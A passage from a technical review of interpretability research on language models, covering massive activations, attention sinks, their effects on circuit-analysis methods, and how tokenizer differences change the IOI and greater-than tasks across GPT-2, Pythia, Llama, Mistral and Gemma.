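D compresses the residual-stream vector x into c. The key has two parts, one computed from c and one that carries position through RoPE and bypasses the compression. Changing the keys or values of one head affects only that head, unlike in grouped-query attention. Changing c affects the values of all heads in the layer and the part of their keys computed from c.

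S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a 114M-parameter model of this kind, with 24 layers of 8 heads, on web text, code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on simple children's stories. They classified its heads on 50 story passages and found five induction heads, all in layer 12. They suggest that gathering these heads in one layer is efficient because induction needs matching information in the keys and values, and both come from c.

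Part of this is plausible, because at layer 12 a simple classifier could recover the current token from c 73.4% of the time, compared with 96.5% from the residual stream. So c keeps much of what an induction head has to copy. But the experiments did not include an intervention on c to test whether the induction heads depend on it. The heads' scores were also low, between 0.19 and 0.25, though even a strong induction head would score lower on ordinary stories, which repeat less than the random sequences in the standard test.

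The contrast with ordinary attention is weaker than it looks. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed in the last layer of their small attention-only models, so the heads can gather in one layer without a shared compressed vector. In their 24-layer and 40-layer models, most induction heads formed before the halfway point, and Yin and Steinhardt found them mostly in the early-middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2. Layer 12 of 24 is not far from that range. S and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only one model, from one random starting point, and had no model with ordinary attention trained on the same data for comparison.

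## Massive activations and attention sinks

Some heads, such as 4.10 in Llama-3.2-3B, attend mostly to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. An attention sink is a token that receives much attention regardless of its content. The residual stream at such a token usually contains a few massive activations, values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. GPT-2 also has attention sinks and massive activations, but removing the massive activations hardly changes it, whereas Llama 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral 7B stop working without them. Some methods that are safe in GPT-2 small can therefore break the later models or give misleading results.

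### Sizes and locations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer's residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations per layer, of which at most four are massive. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) applies the same definition to newer models. The table gives the largest activation magnitude for each model.

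| Model | Largest value | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 450 | Raman and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 301 | Raman and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 328 | Raman and colleagues |
| Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral AI) | 7,100 | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9,057 | Raman and colleagues |

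Raman and colleagues label their model GPT-2, but one of its outliers is in coordinate 1,591, which exists only in the 1,600-dimensional GPT-2 XL. Gemma 3 has the largest values. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) note in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* that they can exceed about 65,500, the limit of a common 16-bit number format. None of these three studies gives the size of Pythia's massive activations.

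GPT-2 XL has larger outlier activations than Llama 3.1 8B, so outlier size alone doesn't distinguish GPT-2 from Llama. Owen and colleagues tested how much models depend on their outliers by setting them to zero in the layer where they first appear. The table shows the effect on perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse.

| Model | Normal perplexity | Outliers set to zero |
|---|---|---|
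| GPT-2 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.1 | 8,977 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.3 | 18,441 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.0 | 26 million |
| Gemma 7B | 6.4 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.1 | 102 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.4 | 7.1 |

Setting the outliers to their average values left perplexity almost unchanged in every model in the table. Llama and Mistral need the outliers, but the outliers carry almost no information about the text, so they work like a constant bias. The MLP type doesn't fully predict this dependence. Falcon-7B has ordinary MLPs, yet its perplexity rose from 10.9 to 110 without the outliers, while Gemma 2 9B has gated MLPs and was hardly affected. Owen and colleagues found nothing that clearly distinguishes the models that need their outliers from those that don't.

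Researchers knew before Llama that GPT-2 has outlier dimensions, coordinates that are large at most tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe 2021 work that found coordinates in GPT-2's second-to-last layer with values up to 3,000. A massive activation is instead a single value at one or a few tokens. None of the 10 outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B or the 25 in Llama 2 13B contains a massive activation. The two kinds of outlier do overlap in Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, where coordinate 1,423 is large at most tokens and exceeds 1,000 at the first.

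The tokens and layers with massive activations also vary between models. In GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B, only the first token has them. In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop or line break has them too, and in Mistral 7B, other punctuation marks and words like "and" and "of" do as well. Gemma 1 and 2 have them only if the text begins with the special start marker. In Llama 2 7B, the values appear in the second layer and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. In Gemma 2, according to *House of Cards* (2024), they grow continuously through the layers and then shrink.

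### How the outliers form

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process mainly in Llama and Qwen models. It has five steps:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it an attention weight of 1. The attention layer then applies the same linear map to the first token in every text, and this map pushes the token's vector towards a particular direction s.
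2. An early MLP layer detects s and writes very large values into a few coordinates.
3. Later layers add little to these coordinates, so the values persist until a layer near the end writes the opposite. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, coordinate 788 is −300.5 early on and a late layer adds 299.75.
4. Before each attention layer, normalization divides the vector by its length. The few huge values dominate the length, so the normalized vector is almost the same whichever token is there.
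5. The key computed from this vector is therefore almost constant too. Heads whose queries lie close to it attend to the first token by default.

The second step relies on the gated MLP. In the responsible neurons of Llama 2 7B, the two reading directions g and r are nearly parallel, and the gate reading is in the range where Swish changes it very little. The neuron's value is then close to a square, and the MLP's output in coordinate k is approximately

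output_k ≈ λ_k (s · x)²

The factor λ_k is very large for a few coordinates and small for the rest. Doubling the match with s quadruples the output, and the affected coordinates grow in fixed proportions because they all depend on the same s. The four largest values in Llama 2 7B fit this pattern if 2,622 and 1,547 belong to one token and 802 and 477 belong to another, since the ratios are 1.69 and 1.68.

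The fourth step erases almost everything about the original token before the vector reaches the attention layer. A vector containing the outliers 2,622 and 1,547 has a length of about 3,044. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, and RMSNorm, leaving aside its learned weights, scales every vector to a length of √4,096 = 64. The two outliers become 55 and 33, while an ordinary value of 0.2 becomes 0.004.

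Whether a token produces massive activations depends much more on its position than on which token it is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each token in the vocabulary at the first position, and over 98% produced massive activations in each of seven models.

Attention sinks let a head do almost nothing. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to attend somewhere even when no token is relevant. Value vectors at sink tokens are usually short, so attending there adds little to the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the sink tokens' contribution in Llama 2 7B is also nearly identical at every position, so it acts as a constant bias.

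Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this explanation by giving a model another way to switch its heads off. They trained a Llama-style 7B model in which a gate on each head's output depends on the current residual-stream vector. The sink ratio, which measures how many heads attend heavily to the sink, fell from 46% to 6.4%, and perplexity stayed at 10.1. Gates that did not depend on the input text left the ratio at about 41%.

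### Why models have them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that massive activations and attention sinks usually occur together because of pre-normalization, which normalizes each layer's input but not its output. Pre-normalization lets huge values build up in the residual stream and then turns them into the near-constant vector that sinks depend on. The team trained variants of the same 7B model on 100 billion tokens each.

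| Variant | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-normalization, gated MLPs | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Output of each layer also normalized | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| As above, but inputs normalized only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Ordinary GELU MLPs | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Trained to predict only positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

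Attention sinks can exist without massive activations, and the last row shows massive activations with few sinks. The same row suggests that a model develops fewer sinks if it never has to predict text from a short context, so sinks probably help heads ignore distant tokens when nearby ones are enough. GELU MLPs produced outliers almost as large as gated MLPs did, so gating doesn't explain the difference between Llama and GPT-2.

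Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo 2 7B, which normalizes the outputs of its layers but not their inputs. Gemma 3 normalizes both and has the largest outliers on record. Owen and colleagues report that its output normalization, which has learned weights, produced these outliers. Normalizing the output therefore limits outliers only if training doesn't make those weights large.

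*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) locates the cause in one layer instead. In Qwen3-4B, massive activations arise in layer 7, where the weights of the MLP and the normalization before it both amplify the first token. From then on, the token's vector points the same way for different inputs, and sinks appear in the next layer. This account fits Llama 2 7B well but some other models less well. Qwen2.5 7B has two such layers, Phi-2's massive activations build up over many layers, and Gemma 2's keep growing.

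The Qwen team proposes that outliers serve to rescale everything else. Suppose the ordinary part of a vector has length 50. Adding one coordinate of 120 raises the total length to 130, so normalization shrinks the ordinary part to 38% of what it would have been. An attention sink has the same effect through the softmax, because weight on the sink leaves less for every other token. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea mainly to outlier dimensions, which it calls residual sinks. The learned normalization weights for these dimensions can be as low as 0.006, compared with an average near 1, so the outlier almost disappears after it changes the scale.

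The tests used 2B-parameter models trained on 120 billion tokens. Capping every value in the residual stream at 100 made training diverge, while a cap of 1,000 raised the final loss only from 1.964 to 1.970. With gates in the attention layers, even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Also adding a gate after normalization reduced the largest value from 2,800 to 430 and slightly lowered the loss. Models seem to need outliers much less when they have another way to rescale.

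These accounts mostly address different questions: where outliers arise, which design lets them grow and what the model gains from them. But they conflict on how much removing normalization harms the model. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues replaced it with a bounded function, perplexity stayed at 10.0, while Qiu and colleagues' models diverged at most learning rates and ended with a loss of 2.216 at the only one that worked. The two groups used different training recipes, so neither result rules out the other.

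### Outliers in a protected channel

If outliers exist because the residual stream has to be both a workspace and the place where the answer accumulates, giving the answer a separate place should remove them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tests this by splitting the stream in two. Layers can write to and erase from the working stream but can only add to the protected stream, and by the end of training the model computes its logits from the protected stream alone. Vemula trained models with 160 million and 290 million parameters, and the table shows the larger ones.

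| Stream the answer comes from | Largest coordinate relative to the median one | Concentration on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard model with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Protected stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Protected stream, with stronger pressure to write rarely | 6.3 | 4.69 |

A concentration above 1 means that the model's most prominent outlier is larger at the first token than on average. The outlier reappeared in the protected stream, where it was smaller but more concentrated at the first token. Pressure to write less made it even more concentrated there. Vemula concludes that the model needs the outlier for some function, though he doesn't claim to know which.

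The result is weaker than it sounds because the model may have copied the outlier from the working stream to the protected one. The map between them starts out as a plain copy, and the outlier is in coordinate 22 in both. Layers also read a little of the protected stream, so it doesn't only store the answer. The standard model's concentration was 1.01, meaning its main outlier wasn't tied to the first token, so the model is a poor example of the phenomenon in Llama. Vemula acknowledges that he trained only one model per design and that all of them are small.

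### What goes wrong in circuit analysis

Cosine similarity, a common way to compare two residual-stream vectors, is the easiest case to work through. Suppose two tokens each have their ordinary content in four coordinates and the value 100 in a fifth. The first token's vector is (3, 4, 0, 0, 100).

| Second token | Similarity of the ordinary content | Similarity with the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0, 0, 100) | 1 | 1 |
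| (0, 0, 3, 4, 100) | 0 | 0.998 |
| (−3, −4, 0, 0, 100) | −1 | 0.995 |
| (3, 4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.05 |

In the third row, the dot product is 10,000 − 25 = 9,975 and both lengths are √10,025, so the cosine similarity is 9,975 / 10,025 = 0.995. The vectors have opposite content but look almost identical because they share the outlier. In the last row, the vectors have identical content but look unrelated because only one has the outlier. Comparisons of vector lengths fail for the same reason. Outlier dimensions also distort these measures in GPT-2, at every token.

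Mean ablation is riskier in the later models. Suppose a coordinate is 2,600 at the first token and 0 at the other 99 tokens of a text, so its average over all positions is 26. Replacing the coordinate with 26 at every position removes 99% of the outlier at the first token, which is nearly as bad as setting it to zero, and adds 26 at the other positions, where it is normally close to 0. The average has to be taken separately for each position, as Wang and colleagues did in GPT-2 small.

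Raman and colleagues replaced the outliers in an MLP layer's output with the average of the whole output, which is close to zero, and the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6.9 to over 21,000. Owen and colleagues instead used averages of the outliers themselves, computed separately for the first token and for later ones, and saw almost no change in Llama. In GPT-2 XL, using the whole-output average raised perplexity only from 14.80 to 14.84, so a researcher who tested the method there would not notice that it was the wrong average.

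Raman and colleagues also zeroed the large neuron values inside the MLP that lead to the outliers. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity only from 6.9 to 7.1, and they conclude that most massive activations are safe to remove. This result is hard to reconcile with the collapse they saw when they removed the outliers at the MLP's output. The remaining neurons may still have written enough of the outlier for later layers to use.

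Patching at the first token can be just as destructive. If two prompts begin with the same token, swapping their first vectors changes almost nothing. But if the prompts differ in length, or the researcher replaces the vector with noise or with a vector from a later position, the outlier disappears and the model performs worse overall. In Llama 2 7B, zeroing four values lowered average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks from 69% to 37%. Any component that helps write the outlier will then look important for every task. This could explain some of the damage from ablating layer 0 in Venkatesh's Qwen2.5 experiments, because the early attention layers prepare the first token for the MLPs that amplify it. Nobody has checked whether the outliers remained after that ablation.

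In Mistral 7B, massive activations could also interfere with patching in the middle of an IOI sentence. The GPT-2 small circuit depends on previous-token heads that write at "and", a word that can carry massive activations in Mistral. Patching there might disrupt the model in ways unrelated to names.

Attention patterns are misleading in a different way. A head that gives 90% of its attention to the first token seems to be reading something there, but a token's contribution to the output also depends on the length of its value vector. If that vector has length 0.05 at the first token and 1 at "Mary", and "Mary" gets the other 10% of the attention, then the first token contributes 0.045 and "Mary" contributes 0.1, more than twice as much.

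### Remedies and what they hide

The simplest remedy is to leave the first token out of plots and averages, as Cheng and colleagues did with the first four positions when they searched for previous-token heads. This hides how often a head is inactive, since a head that attends to the sink 95% of the time can look active when the plot shows only the other 5%. It also fails to remove the outliers at punctuation in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

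Mean ablation with position-specific averages keeps the model working, but it also hides what the component does for the model as a whole. An MLP layer that writes a massive activation writes nearly the same value every time, so replacing its output with the average may make the layer look unimportant. That result shows only that the layer's output doesn't vary with the task, and zero ablation would show that the model needs the layer.

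Before computing cosine similarity, one can delete the outlier coordinates or divide each coordinate by its typical size. If Qiu and colleagues are right, though, the outliers control how strongly the other coordinates affect later layers, and deleting the outliers discards that information. Two vectors that differ only in their outliers can then seem identical, even though the next layer receives the other coordinates of one vector at less than half the strength.

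Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector gives a better picture of what a head moves. However, it makes the sink nearly invisible, along with its one effect, which is to reduce the weight left for other tokens. A head that puts 90% of its weight on a sink has only 10% left for other tokens, and the size of that reduction may be what varies between prompts.

Training a model without outliers avoids these compromises but produces a different model. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key and value to absorb unneeded attention, and massive activations disappeared from their small GPT-2. Owen and colleagues reproduced this in GPT-2, but performance on a common-sense test fell, and the method failed in a 1B-parameter Llama model. They tried several alternatives in that model, including limiting the spread of the weights during training.

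| Change to the 1B Llama model | Largest value | Median value | Average accuracy on later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3% |
| Extra key and value | 1,512 | 3.1 | 49.6% |
| Bounded function in place of normalization | 47 | 1.8 | 49.9% |
| Limited spread of weights | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5% |
| Extra key and value, limited spread | 158 | 0.7 | 52.0% |
| Bounded function, limited spread | 45 | 1.3 | 50.3% |

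Attention still concentrated on a few tokens in every version, so the last two remedies solve the problem of huge values but leave the attention patterns just as hard to interpret. The definition of a massive activation is also fragile. If both numbers come from the same layer, the extra key and value reduced the ratio of largest to median value to about 490, below the threshold of 1,000, even though the largest value went up.

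### Long runs of one token

When asked to repeat one word many times, Llama models can drift into unrelated text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this failure to the mechanism that produces attention sinks, finding that it responds to a long run of one token as if it were the start of a text.

The reason is visible in the formula for a head's output. In the first layer, every token in the run has the same vector x, and the attention weights sum to one, so

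outᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · OV · x = OV · x

If a text begins with a run of one repeated token, every token in the run has the same vector x, so an attention head outputs OV · x there whatever its attention weights are. The first token in any text produces the same output, because it can attend only to itself. RoPE changes only the weights, so it can't distinguish the two cases. If other text comes before the run, its share of the attention shrinks as the run gets longer. Yona and colleagues proved that the last token's representation then converges to that of a single token on its own, for any position encoding that acts only on queries and keys. The argument doesn't apply to GPT-2, because each token's vector there includes its own position vector, so the vectors in the run differ.

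An early MLP layer then amplifies the run as it would the first token. Yona and colleagues found that one or two neurons in each model do this. Zeroing those neurons shortened the vectors both at the start marker and in the run.

| Model | Repeats needed | Layer, counting from zero | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 | 2 | 7003 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 1 | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 4,000 | 1 | 198, 2427 |
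| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 1,200 | 1 | 7310, 8572 |

Layer 1 is the second layer, where Sun, Chen and colleagues also saw the outliers of Llama 2 7B appear. The details vary between models. Some words, such as "dust", don't trigger the effect in Llama 2 however often they repeat, and the other models don't detect the first token the way Llama 2's first attention layer does. Pythia-12B began writing about 3D printing after only 50 repeats of "as", but Yona and colleagues did not look for the neurons in that model, so the cause may be different.

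The standard induction test is mostly unaffected by attention sinks on repeated tokens, because it repeats a sequence of different random tokens and the first layer averages over all of them. Tests that use one repeated token, as filler or as the sequence itself, are vulnerable. In a run of identical tokens, every token after the first follows an earlier copy of the same token, so a head that treats the run as a sink attends to the positions that an induction head should, and would score as one. Conversely, a model that stops repeating a word after 1,000 copies may still have working induction heads.

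If a random sequence has no start marker, its first token carries the massive activation, and normalization erases most of that token's identity before later layers read it. A previous-token head in those layers would have little to copy to the next position, so the first pair in the sequence should not count towards an induction score. Researchers can check any test prompt by plotting the length of the residual-stream vector at each position after the first few layers. Tokens that the model treats as the start of a text stand out in this plot.

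## Tokenizer differences between model families

Researchers wrote the standard circuit prompts for GPT-2's tokenizer, so a model with a different tokenizer can fail them even if it has the circuit. The clearest case is the greater-than task, in which a model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should add two digits that make a later year. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that GPT-2 small gets 100% of these prompts right and Llama-3-8B gets 0%. Llama-3-8B can almost certainly compare two years, but its tokenizer never splits a year into two-digit pieces, so the model has hardly ever seen a year divided the way the prompt requires.

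### One sentence and one year in six tokenizers

The table shows how each tokenizer splits the beginning of the sentence about John and Mary, and the year 1732 with the space before it. A dot separates tokens, and ␣ marks a space.

| Model | Start marker added by default | "When John and Mary" | " 1732" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | When · ␣John · ␣and · ␣Mary | ␣17 · 32 |
| Pythia | No | When · ␣John · ␣and · ␣Mary | ␣17 · 32 |
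| Llama 2 | Yes | ␣When · ␣John · ␣and · ␣Mary | ␣ · 1 · 7 · 3 · 2 |
| Llama 3 | Yes | When · ␣John · ␣and · ␣Mary | ␣ · 173 · 2 |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | ␣When · ␣John · ␣and · ␣Mary | ␣ · 1 · 7 · 3 · 2 |
| Gemma | Yes | When · ␣John · ␣and · ␣Mary | ␣ · 1 · 7 · 3 · 2 |

The other words in the sentence are common and should be one token each in all six vocabularies, which makes fourteen tokens, or fifteen with a start marker.

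*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) shows how GPT-2 splits the year into tokens, and *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* shows this for Llama 3. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the rules behind several other entries. GPT-2 separates numbers from letters and then applies its learned merges, Llama 3.2 first splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, and Gemma 2 splits them into single digits. The remaining entries follow the default settings of the released tokenizers. Anyone comparing models should first run their own prompts through each tokenizer, because software versions can differ in how they treat spaces and start markers.

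### Names in several pieces

GPT-2 has a single token for " Alexander" but splits " Neel" into " Ne" and "el", as Nanda notes in *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*. Splitting a name changes the IOI task.

When a tokenizer splits "Neel" into " Ne" and "el", the logit difference compares only the first pieces of the two names. If the other name also begins with " Ne", the difference is zero whatever the model does. Scoring the second piece as well doesn't fix this, because any model that can copy can easily complete "el" after " Ne".

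Splitting a name into several tokens also changes where the signals appear. In GPT-2 small, the induction heads at the second "John" attend to "and". With "Neel", the token after the first " Ne" is "el", so an induction head at the second " Ne" should attend to "el". Patching only at "and" would show a weak effect, and a researcher might conclude that the model has no induction step. In larger models, heads that copy whole words may perform part of the induction heads' function, as they do in Llama 2 7B.

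Each extra token in a name shifts the later tokens by one position. If the sentences mixed one-token and two-token names, mean ablation with position-specific averages would average activations at "and" with activations at "el", the second token of a split name. The ablation would do more damage than it should, both inside and outside the circuit.

A shift in token positions may affect the model less than it affects the researcher's analysis. Nanda reports that the position signal in the IOI circuit can be patched between sentence patterns that put the names at different absolute positions. He also tested whether GPT-2 small tracks word position as well as token position. He gave the model a fixed opening of about 19 tokens followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each, then trained a linear classifier on the residual stream after layer 3, at the last token of each word, to predict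 the word's place among the seven. The classifier could tell the second word from the third even when both ended at the same token position, though it did much worse on later words.

He spent an afternoon on this and asks readers to treat it with caution. He didn't balance the positions or test whether the model uses the information. The classifier may also have relied on leading spaces. A last token that begins with a space is a whole word, so the text before it probably contains more, shorter words.

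### Spaces and start markers

In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3 and Gemma, "John" at the very start of a text and " John" later on are different tokens. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B add a space to the start of the text, so both occurrences become "␣John". In the sentence "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave a drink to", a head that matches identical tokens can link the two Johns directly in Llama 2, while in GPT-2 it has to match two different vectors. Llama 2 might therefore seem to have stronger duplicate-token heads only because its input was easier.

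Llama 2's tokenizer adds a space before the text, which can break scoring code written for GPT-2. That code finds the answer's token by converting " Mary", with its space, and taking the first token. In Llama 2 the result can be a lone space followed by "␣Mary", so the first token is the same for both names and the logit difference is zero on every prompt. Leaving the start marker on has the same effect, because both answers then begin with the marker. A logit difference of exactly zero is a good sign of a bug, but if only some names are affected, the average over prompts would just look low.

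The tokenizers also treat spaces differently outside of names. According to Altıntaş and colleagues, GPT-2's tokenizer makes each space in a run a separate token, whereas Llama 3.2's can merge several into one, so indented code takes up different numbers of tokens in the two models.

Llama, Mistral and Gemma add a start marker to the beginning of the input by default. GPT-2 and Pythia don't, but many interpretability studies add one to GPT-2 anyway. Hanna and colleagues show GPT-2's attention patterns with a start marker in place, and the analysis library TransformerLens adds one by default. A comparison can therefore go wrong if the marker is missing from Llama or present in only one of two GPT-2 experiments.

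If the beginning-of-sequence marker is missing in Llama 2, the massive activations fall on the first word of the text instead. In a sentence that begins with a name, the model could lose one of the two names before the IOI circuit acts. Adding the marker to only one of two runs also shifts every token in that run by one position. A patch from the run with the marker into the run without it would insert the output from "John" at "and", so the patch would fail or do damage even if the circuit were exactly as expected.

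### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues built their prompts around GPT-2's tokenizer, which has single tokens for common years, including multiples of 100 and the years of the 20th century. Because the tokenizer never splits 1700 into "17" and "00", GPT-2 can't be expected to predict "00" after "17". The researchers therefore used only years from the 12th to the 18th century that split into two pairs of digits, and dropped the lowest and highest such year of each century so that every prompt had at least one right and one wrong answer.

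They scored the model by adding up the probabilities p of all two-digit answers y:

probability difference = Σ(y > YY) p_y − Σ(y ≤ YY) p_y

The average over 10,000 prompts was 81.7%. Probability rises sharply just after YY and drops 15 to 20 years later, probably because the model has learned how long wars and pilgrimages tend to last.

To trace the circuit, they used path patching with prompts in which YY was replaced by 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 will then favour years after 01, which include many wrong answers. The circuit has two stages:

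1. Seven attention heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1) attend from the last token to YY and write a vector that raises the score of YY itself.
2. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 turn this into higher scores for later years. Those in layers 9 and 10 raise the years after YY, the one in layer 11 raises roughly the next 50, and the one in layer 8 works mainly through the others.

The circuit still scored 72.7%, or 89.5% of the model's normal performance, when every other path received the 01 prompts. When only the circuit received them, the score fell to −36.6%. No single neuron in the layer-10 MLP performs the comparison, but the ten most important neurons together roughly do.

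The circuit also handles prices and other sentences about dates, and it is active where it shouldn't be. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small still prefers years after 32 and uses the same components. The task therefore tests a tendency to continue upwards more than it tests arithmetic, which fits the presence of head 9.1, also the model's successor head.

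Three of the seven heads (5.1, 5.5 and 6.9) are known induction heads. The prompt contains "17" followed by "32" and then "17" again, so an induction head at the second "17" attends to "32". This works only because the tokenizer makes "17" a token both times, though Hanna and colleagues don't describe the circuit in these terms.

### What carries over to Pythia

Pythia's tokenizer builds its vocabulary in the same way as GPT-2's, so the original greater-than prompts still make sense. Tigges and colleagues used 200 prompts from Hanna and colleagues' generator. All the Pythia models except the smallest learned the task at about the same rate. The greater-than behaviour appeared immediately after the induction heads did, as expected if the induction step above is real. Circuit size also correlated more strongly with model size than in IOI (0.9 compared with 0.72).

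The match is better established for attention heads than for MLPs, which perform the comparison in GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues followed only attention heads through training, because they consider the general behaviour of the MLPs in this task poorly understood. A smaller issue is that the two vocabularies may keep different years as single tokens, so researchers have to filter the prompts again for Pythia.

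### What the task becomes with other digits

Llama 3 always splits a four-digit number into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, so a number that begins with the two-digit token "17" is already complete. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* reports that Llama-3-8B continues the prompt with whitespace and gives little probability to the task's right answers. Whitespace is the correct prediction given the tokenizer. The induction step also fails, because the earlier year contains the token "173" and there is no earlier "17" token to match.

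A fairer prompt for Llama 3 stops at the space after the second "year". The model must then predict a three-digit token. "174" is right, "172" is wrong, and "173" depends on the next digit. An induction head could help again, since "173" followed the space before the first year.

Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Gemma can continue the original prompt, because "1" and "7" are normal tokens for them. But they have to answer in two steps. Write a for the tens digit, b for the last digit, and y = 10a + b for the two together. Then

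p_y = p(a) · p(b | a)

Scoring both digits of the year takes eleven runs of the model, one for the tens digit and one for the units digit after each of the ten possible tens digits. Scoring only the tens digit can be misleading. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over the twenty years from 1733 to 1752, which are all valid. Its true probability difference is 100%. The tens digit is 3 in seven of those years, 4 in ten and 5 in three. A researcher who counts only tens digits above 3 as right would get 65% − 35% = 30%, and would wrongly report a weak circuit.

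The algorithm has to change too. No token contains "32", so no head can fetch it in one step. A model could fetch "3" when it writes the tens digit and "2" when it writes the last digit, but the second comparison matters only if the tens digits are equal. After "174", for example, any last digit is right. GPT-2's circuit has no equivalent of this condition. The 01 prompts also work less well, because start years from 02 to 09 have the same tens digit as 01, so patching between them would change nothing at the first step. A different circuit in Gemma would therefore be unsurprising, and would be weak evidence about its MLPs or attention.

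Forcing a model to use unfamiliar digit tokens does not solve the problem of tokenizer differences, because it can introduce new errors. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) tested this on IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, which normally writes numbers in groups of up to three digits. When the model could write only single digits, it solved 22 of 60 grade-school maths problems instead of 41. In five of the 19 lost problems, it copied numbers as if they were decimals or version numbers, for example writing 6.4 for 64. The paper attributes this to Granite's training text, where separate single digits occur almost only around full stops. Qwen 3.5 4B, whose tokenizer always splits digits, solved just as many problems under the restriction. Sixty problems is a small sample, but the errors have an obvious source, and a head-by-head analysis of the restricted Granite model would describe those errors rather than its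 normal arithmetic.

### Filtering, matching and aligning prompts

Researchers have three main ways of handling these differences, and each one narrows what the result covers.

The most common way to handle tokenizer differences is to keep only names or answers that are one token long. Wang and colleagues did this for GPT-2, and Venkatesh did it for Pythia and Qwen2.5. Single-token names are common ones, and mostly English if the vocabulary was learned mostly from English text. A larger vocabulary contains more of them, so filtering separately for each model probably gives Gemma rarer names than Llama 2. Using only names that are one token in every model removes that difference but leaves only the most common names. Either way, the filter excludes multi-token names, for which later models may use different heads.

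It also hides how often a model fails on ordinary names. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* reports scores of 71.7% and 73.4% for Llama-3-8B on the two name orders, compared with 92.5% and 87.1% for GPT-2 small. Llama-3.2-3B, however, scored perfectly on Li and Subramani's prompts. The two papers may differ in names, sentences or scoring, and it is unclear which of these lowers Llama's score because they did not use the same prompt set.

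The second approach is to choose prompts to suit each model. For example, Lan and colleagues used only the numerals 1 to 9 for Llama 2. Venkatesh tested each model on the facts it already answered correctly, which were 91 for Pythia-160M and 357 for Pythia-6.9B, so the larger model's test was harder. Using only facts that every model in a family answered correctly left 84 for Pythia, nearly all of the smallest model's facts, so that comparison covers only easy facts. The same restriction left 230 for Qwen2.5, so the tests also differ between the two families.

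Aligning prompts by word avoids throwing any away. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* labels each part of a sentence, such as the noun, the first two digits of the year or the last two, and compares sentences by label instead of by token number. This should work well for names, since " Ne" and "el" can both carry the label of the name they belong to. The bias comes from whoever chooses the labels. The greater-than labels follow GPT-2's split of the year into two halves, but Llama 3's token "173" contains digits from both. Relabelling the prompt can't fix this, because Llama 3 doesn't split the year into the two-digit tokens that GPT-2's circuit works on.

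### Changing only the tokenizer

A few studies vary only the tokenizer, but they measure performance and not circuits.

The most useful models for comparing tokenizers are the 14 that Altıntaş and colleagues trained and released. All have the design of Llama 3.2 1B with untied embeddings, the same starting weights and the same training documents in the same order, but each uses a different existing tokenizer. These include the tokenizers from GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Microsoft's Phi-3, whose tokenizer is based on Llama 2's. When questions contained typos, odd formatting or other changes that alter the tokens, the models with these four tokenizers lost 25% to 26% of their accuracy on average, while the model with an unusual tokenizer called TokenMonster lost 17%.

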